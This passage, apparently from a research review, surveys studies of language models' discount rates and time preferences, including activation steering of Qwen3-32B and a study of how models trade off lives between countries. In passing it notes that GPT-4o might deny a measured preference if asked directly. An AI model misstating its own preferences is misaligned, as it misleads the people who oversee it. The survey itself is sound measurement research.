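Qwen3-4B did much better with gambles. When it reasoned first, it almost always took the option with the higher expected payoff. One explanation is that arithmetic can settle a choice between gambles, whereas a choice about waiting depends on an interest rate or a degree of impatience that the question doesn't supply. Qwen3-8B ran into this problem when choosing between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. It worked out that no realistic interest rate would make $100 grow to $105 in a day, but then kept reconsidering the missing rate and answered that it was indifferent.

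*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether instructions could change a model's patience. The researchers gave 12 models a list of eight choices between a smaller sum and a larger one a few weeks later, all around 20 cents, and asked each model for the number of the first choice in which it would wait. From the answer they calculated a discount factor, which could range from 0.62 to 0.95. If a model followed instructions perfectly, its discount factor would differ by the full 0.33 between a prompt to be present-oriented and a prompt to be future-oriented.

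Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close. GPT-4o discounted more, rather than less, when told to think of the future. Some models gave the same answer every time, while GPT-4o and the smaller Llama model gave scattered answers to the same question. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient in a disaster. Mazyaki and colleagues say that these two models have internalised a future orientation, since they were patient when told to act as an AI. But that patience may only reflect how the models predict an AI would behave, just as their patience as a finance minister reflects a role.

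### Steering a model towards the long term

Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, changed a model's patience without retraining it or instructing it to be patient. They recorded Qwen3-32B's activations, the numbers a language model computes as it processes text, for short-term and long-term answers to 400 questions. They then subtracted the average activations for the short-term answers from the average for the long-term ones. Adding this difference to the model's activations while it writes shifts its answers towards the long term, and subtracting it shifts them towards the short term.

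They then asked the model for advice on whether to take a sum now or a larger one an hour to ten years later. None of the training questions had this form. The table shows the results for the strongest push in each direction, applied at one of the model's 64 layers. The multiplier is how many times larger the later sum had to be for the model to be indifferent, averaged across delays.

| Push | Average multiplier | Share of answers favouring the later sum |
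|---|---|---|
| Towards the short term | 8.34 | 36% |
| None | 2.67 | 55% |
| Towards the long term | 1.12 | 80% |

The effect was largest at ten years. With the push towards the short term, the model advised against waiting even for 100 times as much money. With the opposite push, it advised waiting for less than twice as much. Pushing in a random direction had a much smaller effect, with no consistent sign, so a general disturbance to the model does not explain the result.

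The experiment shows that something inside the model controls its answers about time, but it doesn't show that this is a pure measure of patience. Mráz and Shenk point out that long-term answers in their training data also tended to be more abstract, and short-term ones more urgent. The strongest pushes were also very large, at more than a third of the normal size of the activations. On a trip-planning test, a moderate push towards the long term improved the model's plans, but a very strong one made them worse.

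Rios-Sialer and colleagues steered a smaller Qwen model in a similar way and multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. If developers can change a model's patience this easily, a measurement of it applies only to the version and setting tested, and they would have to repeat it after changing either.

### Whether the tasks explain the disagreements

The consistent curves in *Utility Engineering* are partly compatible with the disorder that Tak and colleagues found. *Utility Engineering* excluded models without consistent curves, and Tak and colleagues mostly tested models small enough that the same rule might have excluded many of them.

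The results for GPT-4o are harder to reconcile, since its choices formed a smooth curve in one study and looked close to random in another. The question format may explain the difference. Mazeika and colleagues asked for one choice at a time and combined many answers, which averages out noise. Mazyaki and colleagues asked for a single number, which required the model to compare eight pairs of sums without showing its work. The stakes also differed ($1,000 versus 20 cents), and people tend to discount small sums more steeply. Because the studies differ in several ways, we can't tell which difference mattered.

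The two tests of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B used the same immediate sums and delays and differed only in the later sums, so neither the stakes nor the delays can explain why the results conflict. Most likely, these two models have no stable discount rate. The same may not be true of larger models, which Rios-Sialer and colleagues did not test in this way.

Some of the experiments also differed in whether the model was asked for its own choice ("Which would you prefer?") or for advice ("What should I choose?"). A model could give patient advice because most financial guidance recommends saving, even if it would choose differently for itself.

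### What choices about money leave open

A discount rate for money is weak evidence of pure time preference, because money can earn interest while its owner waits. Choices between earlier and later payments also involve only one recipient, not people living at different dates.

The tests are also too coarse to distinguish between the rates economists propose. Stern uses a pure time preference rate of 0.1% a year and Nordhaus uses 1.5%, a difference of about 11 cents on $100 over four weeks. Longer delays would help, but extending a fitted curve to later generations is guesswork. If money a year away has a weight of 0.5, money 200 years away has a weight of about 0.005 on a hyperbolic curve and 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ on an exponential one.

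A hyperbolic curve doesn't show that a model would abandon its plans. To test that, researchers could offer the model $100 today or $110 in two weeks, then delay both payments by a month and see whether its choice changes. Tak and colleagues included some choices in which both payments came later, but their analysis used only the gap between the dates, so it could not detect a reversal.

Mazeika and colleagues measured how models trade off lives between countries, rather than between dates. They had models choose between outcomes involving different numbers of people from different countries, then used the choices to calculate how many lives in one country each model treated as equal to one life in another. GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, although it might deny this preference if asked directly.

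The same method could compare people born in 2000 with people born in 2300. The questions would have to state that the later people will certainly exist and how well off they will be. Otherwise, a low value for them might reflect doubt about the future rather than a time preference. The questions would also need a common baseline. Mazeika and colleagues warn that a model may assign little value to a cure for cancer if it assumes cancer has already been cured. The value it assigns to saving lives in 2300 could likewise depend on its assumptions about that century.

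All of these tests also rely on what models say they would choose. Mazeika and colleagues describe stated preferences as their main source of evidence, and they checked whether these predict answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named the option they had valued most highly just over 60% of the time. That is far better than chance, but the open questions also tested only what the models said. Letting an AI system act would give stronger evidence about its objective. For example, researchers could give it a health budget to divide between patients now and patients in later decades, and see whether it kept to its stated weights without being asked about them.
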